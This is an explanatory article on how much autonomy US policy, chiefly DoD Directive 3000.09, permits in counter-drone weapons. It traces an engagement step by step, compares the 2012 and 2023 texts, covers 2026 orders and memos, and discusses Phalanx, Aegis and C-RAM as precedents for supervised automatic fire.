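# How much autonomy the United States permits in counter-drone engagements

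## How a counter-drone engagement runs and where a person can decide

A counter-drone system is a set of sensors, command software and weapons that finds and stops hostile drones. The United States military uses these systems on bases, vehicles and ships. Its troops have died because they lacked a working defense. On January 28, 2024, a drone struck a US base in Jordan, killing three service members and injuring more than 40, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025).

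Software in these systems already does most of the watching and much of the aiming. Policy, as much as engineering, determines whether it may also pick out a drone and fire on it or must wait for a person. The Department of Defense sets that policy in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The directive applies to both lethal and non-lethal force, so it covers jammers as well as guns. Autonomy is somewhat less controversial here than in weapons meant to kill people, because the targets are objects ("materiel targets" in the directive). It is still controversial because a weapon that mistakes an airplane for a drone may kill everyone aboard.

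### The drones and the weapons

Military planners sort drones into five groups by weight, speed and usual altitude. The limits and examples below come from the U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a manual for brigades and smaller units.

| Group | Weight (pounds) | Usual altitude (feet) | Hostile or commercial example | US example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–20 | below 1,200 | DJI Mavic | RQ-11 Raven |
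| 2 | 21–55 | below 3,500 | SKY-09P | ScanEagle |
| 3 | 56–1,320 | below 18,000 | Shahed | RQ-7B Shadow |
| 4 | over 1,320 | below 18,000 | Forpost | MQ-1C Gray Eagle |
| 5 | over 1,320 | above 18,000 | Wing Loong II | MQ-9 Reaper |

The Pentagon's counter-drone offices use "small" for drones in Groups 1 to 3, while the Army manual uses it only for Groups 1 and 2. The Iranian Shahed-136, which can carry about 50 kilograms of explosive, is therefore small by the offices' definition but not by the Army's.

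An effector is whatever stops the drone. Guns, from rifles to the 30mm cannon on Army and Marine Corps vehicles, fire projectiles at it from short range. Missiles such as the Stinger carry a warhead to it from farther away. Guided rockets, which are older unguided rockets fitted with a guidance kit, do a similar job. Interceptor drones, such as Raytheon's Coyote, the Army's mainstay, fly out and destroy the target or disable it by nonkinetic means. Lasers burn through the drone, and nets catch it. High-power microwave weapons emit a radio-frequency beam that disrupts or burns out its electronics. Electronic defeat works on the drone's signals instead. Jammers drown out its control link or satellite navigation, spoofers feed it false positions, and takeover tools seize its control link. Electronic defeat can still cause damage, because a drone that loses its signals may crash onto something.

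### One drone, from first contact to wreckage

Suppose a Shahed-type drone is flying toward a base defended by the Army's fixed-site Low, Slow, Small Unmanned Aircraft System Integrated Defeat System (LIDS). The system combines radars, daylight and infrared cameras, command software, a jammer and Coyote interceptors.

Defenders have little time to stop a drone. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems*, a trade-press account of a Pentagon handbook from July 2026, puts the speed of medium drones such as the Shahed-136 at 70 to 140 miles an hour. At 120 miles an hour, a drone covers ten kilometers in about three minutes and the last two kilometers in 37 seconds. Every step below has to fit into the time left after the radar first detects the drone.

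Machines do most of the detection. Radar measures range, direction and speed, and cameras confirm a shape or a heat source. Some sites add microphones for motor noise and receivers for radio signals. The U.S. Army considers no single type of sensor fully reliable, so units network several. People decide where to place the sensors and which approaches to cover, and soldiers on air-guard duty still scan the sky by eye. When a drone is detected, Army software automatically warns subordinate units, with voice radio as the backup. An early warning is useful even if the shot later misses because, as the Modern War Institute's *Understanding the Counterdrone Fight* points out, troops can take shelter while the air defense operators work their systems.

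A sensor report gives an object's position at one moment. Software combines successive reports into a track, which is a running estimate of a single object's position, speed and likely identity. This step needs almost no human help, but the person who later approves an engagement is approving a track on a screen. If the software has merged two aircraft into one track, that person has approved engaging both without knowing it.

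Identification is harder, and the division of work between people and software is less clear. Army doctrine describes two methods. Positive identification relies on features of the object itself: what a camera shows, what it emits, or whether it answers IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query to which equipped friendly aircraft reply. Procedural identification relies on where and how the object flies. If the airspace plan has no friendly aircraft in that corridor at that height and time, the track is suspect. Many friendly drones carry no IFF equipment, so a drone's failure to reply proves little, and some friendly drones are the same model as the enemy's. Software can compare a track with the airspace plan and stored signatures, then flag a probable match. Brigade planners must decide beforehand who has the authority to declare what the track is.

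Then comes the decision, which the Army manual splits in two: whether to engage at all, and by what means. Engagement authorization is a person's decision that a given track, or a group of tracks, may be attacked. Commanders shape it in advance through the rules of engagement and through a setting that the Army calls weapons control status. Under "weapons hold" a unit may fire only in self-defense or on orders from above. Under "weapons tight" it may engage only drones that it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" any drone that it has not positively identified as friendly. A brigade can apply a status to one kind of weapon, one volume of airspace or one type of aircraft. It can also push the authority to fire down to lower units, at a price: the response comes faster and the risk of shooting down friendly drones goes up. (The Army brought out a newer edition of the manual in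 May 2025, as Soldier Systems' *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations* reported.)

A quick reference guide from Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which has coordinated US drone defense since 2025, has a shorter list. *Military publishes handbook on how to identify, react to, and hide* (Nieberg, 2026) gives the guide's four steps as detect, track and identify, defeat, and report. The decision to fire is not a separate step.

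Once a person has authorized the attack on the Shahed, software takes over again. Radar guides the Coyote toward the track, and the Block 2C version also has its own seeker and warhead, according to DVIDS's *Coalition Forces Test Coyote UAS in Base Defense Exercise at Al-Tanf Garrison* (2025). Software can also control when a rifle fires. With the computerized sight described in the U.S. Army's *Drone busting*, the soldier chooses a drone, locks onto it and begins to squeeze the trigger. The computer then shows crosshairs for the soldier to align, calculates the odds of a hit, and lets the trigger pull finish only when a hit is likely, which can take from a few seconds to two minutes.

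The last step is to check the result. Other sensors and weapons stay on the track in case the first shot missed, and the Coyote can reportedly loiter and attack again. A second shot at the same track probably needs no second authorization under the directive, because the person selected a target rather than a single shot. Operators using a jammer keep transmitting until the drone is inoperable. Bomb-disposal specialists then make the wreckage safe.

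### Three categories of weapon

The directive classifies weapon systems by who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. "Target selection" means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the munition to its target. Fire-and-forget missiles also qualify if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the selected targets when it switches on. Against the Shahed drone, the system engages only after an operator designates the track at a console, and then completes the engagement itself.

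An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Here the crew switches the weapon on with a set of criteria, and the weapon finds the Shahed, matches it to those criteria and fires, even if nobody at the base has noticed the drone.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system does the same, but it is designed so that operators can stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. Suppose the base has a gun in automatic mode, which fires on any track that meets preset criteria unless a person stops it. The Navy's Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that defends ships at close range, has such a mode. When the Shahed's track meets the criteria for speed, height and heading, the operator's screen shows that the gun is about to engage, and the operator has a few seconds to stop it before it fires.

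The directive treats supervised weapons as autonomous weapons that an operator can stop, though some are exempt from the senior Pentagon review that other autonomous weapons need. The practical difference from a semi-autonomous weapon is that a supervised one can fire while its operator hesitates.

The Department of Defense wrote "human-supervised" in its 2012 text where it now writes "operator-supervised". Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the newer definition of an autonomous weapon drops "human" before "operator", but also that the glossary defines an operator as a person. The categories therefore have not changed.

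### Why "in the loop" is too coarse

Officials and journalists usually speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons respectively. The trouble is that a person can give approval at several levels, and the phrases do not specify which. Set against the directive's definitions, the levels come out roughly like this:

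| What the person approves | What software then settles | Category |
|---|---|---|
| One track | Aim, timing, guidance | Semi-autonomous |
| A group, such as twelve drones now on the screen in one formation | The order of attack as well | Semi-autonomous, if the group is discrete |
| A zone, such as any unidentified drone in a given block of air for ten minutes | Which objects qualify, and when to fire on each | Autonomous; supervised if operators can halt it |
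| The switch to automatic mode | The same, wherever the preset criteria apply | Autonomous; supervised if operators can halt it |

The distinction between the second and third rows matters most. In the directive, a "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, not a general class of targets or a specific type, such as one model of aircraft. A person who designates "those twelve Shaheds" has selected the targets. If the person specifies only "all Shaheds," the weapon selects the targets by applying that description to what it detects.

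This distinction is harder to apply in mass attacks. Suppose an operator approves engaging a raid of twelve drones, and the radar then finds a thirteenth behind them. If the software adds it to the group without asking the operator, it has selected a target, and the system is arguably no longer semi-autonomous. The glossary has no rule for drones added to a group after approval. A designer could require a new approval for the thirteenth drone, which would keep the system semi-autonomous but delay the response by some seconds.

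Approving a zone or a mode is still a serious human decision. The Congressional Research Service explains that the directive's requirement of human judgment over the use of force means broader human involvement in how, when, where and why people use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander who opens one block of air to automatic fire for ten minutes, after checking that no friendly aircraft will enter it, has exercised judgment without looking at the drone. Someone who hears that "a human is in the loop" would probably assume that a person had looked at it.

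Official texts also differ on where to draw the line. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, the task force's July 2026 handbook states that artificial intelligence sorts sensor data and flags anomalies but does not decide what to engage, and it allows more autonomy in combat than in homeland defense. Taken literally, the statement about artificial intelligence is stricter than the directive, which allows for weapons that select their own targets. But the handbook is an orientation document and does not set doctrine, so the directive's categories are the binding ones. The task force is also testing far more autonomous software. Defense Daily's *Development Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing* describes a July 2026 trial at Fort Benning, Georgia, of an interceptor drone meant to detect small drones and ram them on its own. Operators and Army officials there judged that the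 technology needed more work before production.

### Four positions on the decision to fire

Supporters of supervised automatic fire at close range argue that a person cannot approve shots one by one in the last seconds of an attack. They would let the weapon fire on anything that meets narrow preset criteria while an operator watches, ready to stop it.

Others want a person to authorize each shot, because sensors still confuse friendly and civilian aircraft with hostile drones and a person may catch the error. Software could handle every step before the authorization and help that person decide faster.

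One argument for wider autonomy is that an attacker can launch too many drones at once for any crew to approve each shot. Proponents of this view think software should distribute targets among weapons and fire across the whole defended area, and that the human decision should come earlier, when a commander sets the zone, duration and criteria for firing.

Under the remaining position, the degree of autonomy depends on how much harm an effector can do. Jamming or takeover might run automatically, while a person would have to approve a missile launch. A mistaken jam may interrupt a friendly drone's signal for a minute, but a missile strike on the wrong aircraft can't be undone.

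## What DoD Directive 3000.09 permits against drones

The Pentagon could adopt any of the four positions without rewriting Directive 3000.09. The directive does not ban any class of weapon or require a person to approve each shot, though a commander can require such approval through the rules of engagement. The directive mainly controls who must approve a weapon before troops get it. Some weapons need only the ordinary acquisition process, while others also need senior review, in which three top Pentagon officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. A supervised gun that fires automatically to defend a base does not need senior review, nor does an automatic jammer, but an interceptor that hunts drones over a wide area usually would.

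Official statements can suggest a stricter rule than the directive sets. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets," according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which describes a new targeting doctrine under which AI is expected to start actions while people monitor. At most, the official was describing current practice, which can change without a change to the directive. The lack of a ban was also a factor in a contract dispute that year. The AI company Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful, as the Associated Press reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial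 Intelligence* (2026).

### The 2012 and 2023 texts

The Department of Defense issued the original directive on November 21, 2012, and replaced it on January 25, 2023. Both versions list the uses of autonomy that need only ordinary approval and require senior review for the rest.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt from senior review; on uncrewed platforms, they must not select new targets if the link fails | Exempt if they have no mode meant for autonomous operation |
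| Targets of supervised weapons | Anything except humans | Materiel targets |
| Attacks that supervised weapons may intercept | Time-critical or saturation attacks, in local defense | The same, for bases and crewed platforms |
| Fixed sites | Static defense of manned installations | Static defense of installations with personnel, including by weapons located elsewhere |
| Crewed platforms | Onboard defense | Onboard defense, networked defense or both |
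| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption for supervised weapons that defend them | Supervised weapons may defend them once they are operationally deployed |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force | Autonomous use against materiel, "such as some forms of electronic attack" | Autonomous use against materiel, with no example |
| Waiver of senior review | Three officials may request it; legal review stays mandatory | Any one of four officials may request it; the clause has no exception for legal review |

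The 2023 text's addition of the word "networked" is probably the most useful change for drone defense. The 2012 text covered onboard defense of a crewed platform, which most naturally meant a ship's gun protecting its own ship. Under the 2023 text, a launcher on one ship can protect another ship, and one on a hill can protect a base several kilometers away. Counter-drone units already connect their sensors over a network, so a rule that tied each weapon to the platform it protected would have suited them badly.

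A new exemption allows a supervised weapon to select and engage materiel targets without senior review to defend "operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels." The exemption for bases and crewed platforms applies only to local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks, but the new one has neither limit. Read literally, the directive gives a supervised weapon more latitude to defend an uncrewed vessel than a crewed one. The drafters may have assumed that the same limits would apply to both, but they did not include them in the new exemption.

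Drones qualify as targets under both the earlier wording, "anything except humans," and the current wording, "materiel targets." The status of crewed aircraft is less clear. The glossary defers to the Department's dictionary for the meaning of "materiel," and the exemption is not limited to uncrewed aircraft, so a base gun built to stop both drones and attack jets could qualify. If such a gun misidentified an airliner as a drone, the word "materiel" would give the passengers little protection. They would depend on the testing requirements, the rules of engagement, the law of war and an operator stopping the gun in time.

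In 2023, the Department also dropped a sentence from the 2012 directive that required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed not to select and engage new targets on their own when communications degraded or failed. The 2023 exemption covers only semi-autonomous weapons "without any modes of operation" meant to be autonomous. That probably excludes a drone built to start choosing its own targets when jammed, since such behavior amounts to an autonomous mode, but lawyers now have to infer this from the wording.

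The 2023 revision softened the testing requirement. The 2012 version required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons would work as expected against an adaptive enemy, while the 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence" that they will. But the revision tightened the limits on a single engagement. The 2012 version required a weapon to complete an engagement within the time that commanders and operators intended, or else stop or seek more input from an operator. The 2023 version adds limits on geographic area and other operational constraints, so an interceptor that chases a drone past the edge of its assigned airspace should break off or get new instructions.

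### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Both versions require that a weapon's design allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The 2023 glossary defines neither "appropriate" nor "human judgment." The Congressional Research Service says the phrase does not require manual control. That reading fits the rest of the directive, which exempts supervised weapons that fire without an operator's approval.

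The directive requires the weapon's interface to make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The interface must also show the system's status and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The military services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment over the use of force. Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates the weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

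For an automatic gun at a base, a commander would exercise most of the judgment before the first drone appears, when choosing automatic mode and setting the criteria for firing. The directive requires the weapon to allow these decisions, but how well the people on duty make them depends on training and orders.

"Appropriate" is vague for a practical reason. A crew with a few seconds to stop a missile cannot give it the same attention as a crew with ten minutes to watch a slow surveillance drone. A fixed minimum for both would either keep the first crew from using its weapon in time or require almost nothing of the second. But the vague wording makes compliance hard to judge from outside, because the text gives an inspector no basis for saying that four seconds of supervision is enough and two is too little.

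The directive's glossary says that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives," not achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. An engagement is unintended if it hits people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, or if collateral damage exceeds what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The Department therefore accepts some chance that an automatic weapon will hit the wrong aircraft, but does not put a number on that chance.

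### Senior review and waivers

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both rounds of senior review. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the review before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the review before fielding.

In the earlier round, the officials check whether commanders can exercise judgment over the weapon and whether it will keep to the time and area they intend. They also check whether its target-selection logic and planned use account for risks to "non-targets," which for a counter-drone weapon would include friendly drones and passing airplanes. They need a test plan and a preliminary legal review as well. In the later round, they look for test results under realistic conditions that include enemy countermeasures, proof that engineers can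 reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unwanted behavior, and a full legal review. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the environment or the data that could cause failures.

An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. This could matter a great deal for counter-drone software, because developers have to update it as enemies change their drones, and the directive does not specify how large an update must be to count as substantial. A military service can ask a working group of Pentagon officials for advice on whether a weapon needs senior review.

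Some weapons are exempt from senior review, in which three senior officials personally verify a weapon's design, including how it handles objects that are not targets. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review. Acquisition guidance must require program officials to document why a weapon is exempt, both before formal development and before fielding. Combatant commanders, who run US forces in a region or mission area, need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in ways that fall outside the exemption. For example, a gun's exemption for base defense does not cover mounting it on a vehicle and sending it to clear a valley of drones.

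In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review that a weapon would otherwise require, if any one of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman asks. Under the 2012 text, the deputy secretary could not waive legal review. The 2023 clause does not repeat that limit, but a separate paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon they buy or modify. A waiver therefore probably removes the senior officials' check that the legal review took place, but not the duty to conduct it. The Department must also notify Congress of waivers, which gives lawmakers a chance to object, but the deputy secretary does not need their consent.

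### Five weapons under the text

The answers below apply the directive's 2023 wording to five plausible weapons. The directive has no worked examples of this kind, and some of the answers are open to dispute.

The local-defense exemption best fits a gun at a crewed base. A supervised gun in automatic mode stays in place, defends an installation with personnel and fires at drones, so it needs no senior review. It is less clear which drones count as "attacks." Twelve Shaheds flying toward the base are plainly attacking it, but a quadcopter hovering outside the fence with a camera may not be. A single drone that the radar picks up ten kilometers away might leave the crew enough time to decide for themselves, and the directive defines neither "time-critical" nor "saturation." Because the exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, the gun remains exempt when a camera drone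 turns up. But a commander who left it in automatic mode for weeks, against everything that flew nearby, would be stretching the exemption.

The answer is much the same for the same gun on a truck in a moving convoy, because the word "static" applies only to the defense of installations. A truck is a platform, so a supervised gun may defend it if people are aboard, and may defend the other crewed trucks through networked defense. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles covers any driverless trucks once they are operationally deployed. Soldiers walking beside the trucks are not covered in their own right, because a squad on foot is neither an installation nor a platform. They would benefit when the gun protects the truck next to them, but a supervised automatic weapon intended specifically for foot patrols appears to need senior review, even though the patrol may be more exposed than anyone in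 the convoy.

The directive does not apply to an unstaffed radar, which is not a weapon, but it does apply to a supervised automatic gun that defends the radar. Neither exemption seems to fit this gun, because the site has no personnel and is not a vehicle or a vessel. On the plain wording, the gun needs senior review, although the same gun would not need it if it protected a driverless truck. A lawyer could argue that the radar is part of the networked defense of a staffed base, so protecting it protects the people there. The text offers only limited support for that argument, because its reference to networked defense concerns where the weapon is, and the thing defended must still be an installation with personnel. The text also leaves open whether weekly visits by a technician would count as having personnel at the site. The simplest solution would be to have a remote operator select each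 target, which would make the gun semi-autonomous and remove the need for senior review.

The directive gives automatic jammers the widest permission. It exempts autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets, provided that they also comply with the Department's policy on non-lethal weapons. A jammer therefore does not need an operator who can interrupt it, does not have to defend anything in particular, and can act against a drone that is not attacking. However, the glossary defines neither "non-lethal" nor "non-kinetic," and a jammed drone may fall on someone. The natural reading is that the exemption concerns only the force the weapon itself applies, so a crash would not count, but the directive does not settle the point. Lasers and high-power microwave weapons are harder to classify because both can physically destroy parts of an aircraft without firing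 a projectile. Tools that take over a drone's control link may fall outside the directive, because it excludes "cyberspace capabilities" without defining them.

When a system combines effectors, different rules can apply to each one. In the Army's LIDS, the jammer could run automatically under the non-kinetic exemption, but the exemption would not cover the Coyote interceptor. If software launched the Coyote without waiting for a person to select the target, that function would have to meet the conditions for local defense or go to senior review.

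The last weapon is an interceptor drone that patrols an area, picks its own target and rams it. Ramming is kinetic, so the jammer's exemption does not apply. Whether the interceptor needs senior review then depends on where it patrols and whether anyone can call it off. One that circles above a staffed base under an operator's supervision could qualify as networked defense of the installation. One that roams the front line in search of enemy drones is hard to describe as local defense and would need senior review. The directive does not define how far "local" extends. If a drone counts as a "vehicle," an interceptor that escorts friendly surveillance drones might also qualify under the exemption for uncrewed vehicles, which does not contain the word "local."

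Supervision is a bigger problem for this interceptor than for a gun. A gun's operator may be able to cut its power from the next room, but an interceptor's operator depends on a radio link that the enemy will try to jam. To count as operator-supervised under the directive, a weapon must be designed so that operators can terminate engagements even "in the event of a weapon system failure," and the glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. An interceptor that keeps pursuing targets after it loses contact is therefore hard to classify as operator-supervised. One that automatically breaks off when the link fails fits the definition better, though an enemy could then defeat it with a jammer.

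### The order to update the directive

The directive's wording may change soon. On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI across the national security agencies. It gave the secretary of defense, whom the administration now calls the secretary of war, 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. Searches in early December 2026 found no published revision. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without making the new text public, but the 2023 text is the latest available for checking a weapon's status.

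The order gives few clues about the new rules. The update must account for how quickly AI is changing and ensure that the military adopts AI deliberately and keeps it within the chain of command. The order does not repeat the phrase about human judgment or mention drone defense or any of the directive's exemptions. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the order places accountability for AI use within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. A commander could either open a zone to automatic fire or reserve every shot for a person under that arrangement.

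The order's general policy could support either loosening or tightening the directive. One part directs agencies to speed up adoption and eliminate unnecessary barriers, and officials could cite it to widen the exemptions or drop a round of senior review. Another requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That is close to the directive's concept of a supervised weapon, and a drafter could use it to require every automatic counter-drone weapon to have a working stop control. Even a published revision might not show the whole policy, because the order also calls for a classified annex.

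Congress could change the rules by statute. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 defense bill would authorize a US Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line and operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This would affect the decision to fire indirectly, through weapons testing. Under the directive, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation judges whether autonomous weapons under that office's oversight have been tested realistically. The new command might take over some of that work for weapons that it also wants to field. In early October 2026, the provision existed only in the Senate committee's bill, and it was uncertain whether the final bill would include it.

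### Faster reviews, unchanged firing rules

Hegseth has meanwhile moved to speed up the ordinary reviews of counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reported that he signed a five-page memo on September 28, 2026, requiring approval authorities to treat delay as an operational risk. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, apparently a repost of the Department's press release, gives the main terms. Lawyers should generally finish a required weapon review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use case unless a material change creates a new risk. If an approval authority has not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's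 office.

Rejecting a request to use a counter-drone system also takes more work now. The official must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. When tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim, conditional or time-limited approval so troops can use the system while the longer paperwork continues. Commanders are to weigh the danger of delay as well as the danger of using the weapon. That is a fair demand when troops have died for lack of a working defense, but it puts more pressure on reviewers who have doubts than on those who don't.

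The memo does not change who may fire or when. According to the Department's release, the memo leaves in place existing policies and procedures for operational use, including those under the federal statute on protecting certain military facilities from drones. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* states that guidance Hegseth signed on December 8, 2025, gives commanders on the ground within the United States discretion to defend their airspace. The memo targets four barriers: permission to connect systems to military networks, access to radio frequencies, weapons safety reviews and legal reviews. Senior review under Directive 3000.09 is not among them, but it is less clear whether the 30-day rule applies to the officials who conduct that review.

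Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a corrected copy of the guidance dated November 5 requires the services to send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal advisor. The September version routed them through a deputy general counsel for the Pentagon's unmanned-systems programs. Hegseth also removed a line that would have had that deputy help coordinate a review before fielding. Pentagon spokespersons did not immediately explain the change. It may raise a concern because the legal advisor works for the organization responsible for getting counter-drone systems into use, although the general counsel still receives every completed review.

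The faster timetable matters most for weapons that are exempt from senior review, because the ordinary safety and legal reviews are the main checks they face before fielding. Suppose the Army has completed a safety review of an automatic gun at a remote desert base and wants to install the same gun, with the same software, at a base beside a civilian airport. Under the memo, the Army needs a new safety review only if the airport traffic counts as a material change that creates a new risk. It clearly should count, and the directive separately requires the services to watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing. But a reviewer working under a 30-day deadline has to notice the difference and insist that it matters.

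## The case for supervised automatic fire: Phalanx and C-RAM

The Navy has used Phalanx, a gun that can fire without a person's approval, for more than four decades. It first deployed the gun aboard the carrier USS America in 1980, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The Army later put the same gun on trailers to protect bases in Iraq and Afghanistan. Supporters of supervised automatic fire see drones as another incoming target for such guns. They would keep the range short and a crew on watch, which is close to what the directive's local-defense exemption already allows.

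Supporters' best argument for automatic fire is that an operator may not have time to approve each shot. According to Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)*, an Iraqi Silkworm missile flew toward the battleship USS Missouri at 605 knots in February 1991. At that speed, a missile covers its last mile in about five seconds. In that time, an operator who had to approve the shot would need to notice the alert, judge it and press a button, and the gun would still have to hit the missile. If the operator froze or was looking at another screen, the missile would reach the ship, whereas in automatic mode the gun would fire without waiting for the operator.

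Supporters can add that the military accepted this trade-off long ago. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot missile system among weapons that can, under defined conditions, engage targets without a person firing each shot. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) considers such defenses uncontroversial, despite accidents that killed friendly forces and civilians. He suggests two reasons: crews may have only seconds to respond, and some observers believe that people meaningfully oversee the weapons. He doubts this oversight is meaningful, because operators tend to trust the machine and have little time to overrule it. He thinks the most important human decisions come earlier, when people position the weapon, set its limits and turn it on.

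### How Phalanx fires

Phalanx combines a six-barreled 20mm gun with two radars and a computer on a single mount. It can work without the ship's other sensors.

The search radar scans the surrounding air and uses moving-target indication to separate moving objects from the background. The computer evaluates these objects, and the track radar follows the most threatening one, measuring its range, speed and direction.

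The computer classifies an object as a threat based on its movement. It checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its course could bring it into the ship, and whether its speed falls within set limits. These checks exclude an airliner crossing several miles away or a balloon drifting too slowly, but they don't identify the object or its owner. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* includes footage of a Phalanx on USS Germantown turning to aim at a friendly Harrier jet during an operational test.

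In automatic control, Phalanx ranks the first six threats at about 10,000 yards and engages at 4,000, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*. A missile as fast as the Silkworm would take about 18 seconds to fly between those two ranges and would reach the ship 12 seconds later. Those 18 seconds are the crew's best chance to prevent a mistaken engagement.

The gun fires 3,000 or 4,500 rounds a minute, depending on the model and setting. Some of the first rounds will probably miss, so the radar tracks the outgoing rounds as well as the target, the computer measures the gap between them, and the mount shifts its aim to close it. Engineers call this closed-loop spotting, and the correction takes a fraction of a second. The computer then assesses whether the target is destroyed and moves on to the next one.

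In automatic mode, the computer carries out this whole sequence. In manual mode, it finds and tracks the target and recommends firing, but an operator has to fire the gun. The operator can use a panel near the gun or one in the ship's combat information center, where the crew monitors the battle. In the directive's terms, Phalanx is semi-autonomous in manual mode and operator-supervised in automatic mode.

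An operator who sees the gun engaging the wrong object can use the hold-fire override to break off the engagement, but can't recall rounds already fired. At the higher rate of fire, the gun shoots 75 rounds for each second the operator delays.

### Aegis and ship-wide automatic fire

Aegis links the radars, command software and missiles of a Navy cruiser or destroyer, so a mistaken automatic engagement could hit something much farther away than a Phalanx burst could. According to Deveraux, the crew sets the conditions for an engagement in advance, and the system's modes differ in how much authority they give the software to act on those conditions. In the "auto-special" setting, Aegis can fire on tracks that meet the conditions unless the crew intervenes.

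The Navy's Ship Self-Defense System offers a similar range of settings. According to *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a page of Navy training material, it can only recommend when to engage or, in automatic mode, fire weapons, jam the threat or launch decoys by itself. The system also combines radar detections with replies to IFF queries, which provide some evidence of identity that Phalanx's own radars do not.

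Aegis is a weak precedent for unsupervised weapons. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre, a defense analyst who helped write the 2012 directive, objects to the claim that the military has "done full auto before." He says a fair comparison would be a crew that switched Aegis to full auto-special, pointed the ship at enemy territory and got off. For decades, crews have stayed aboard to supervise the system and turn it off if necessary. Aegis is therefore a much stronger precedent for automatic fire with an operator at the controls, the position in this section, than for an interceptor roaming beyond radio contact.

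### C-RAM over a populated base

In June 2004, US commanders in Iraq asked urgently for protection against rockets and mortars. They received C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), a network of radars, alarms and command software with a trailer-mounted Phalanx as its gun. The gun reached its first base in Iraq in May 2005, according to *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, the Pentagon test office's report for fiscal 2006.

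The system warns before it fires. Radars detect a rocket or mortar round in flight and predict where it will land. Software combines their data and sets off alarms only in the part of the base that is in danger. The U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) explains that the gun's own radar passes a target to its tracking mode only if the round threatens the protected area.

Shots that miss at sea fall into the water, but over a base they land on tents, roads and nearby towns. The naval Phalanx fires dense metal penetrators designed to punch through a missile, and its maker, Raytheon, warned in a 2007 briefing that these could be lethal when used on land. C-RAM instead fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves in the air if they hit nothing.

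Self-destructing rounds reduce the danger but do not remove it. Army Recognition's *C-RAM Centurion Phalanx* puts a typical engagement at around 300 rounds. If, to take an illustrative rate, one round in a hundred failed to explode, three live shells would fall to the ground along with fragments from the rest. A mistaken engagement can therefore hurt people even when the gun misses the aircraft.

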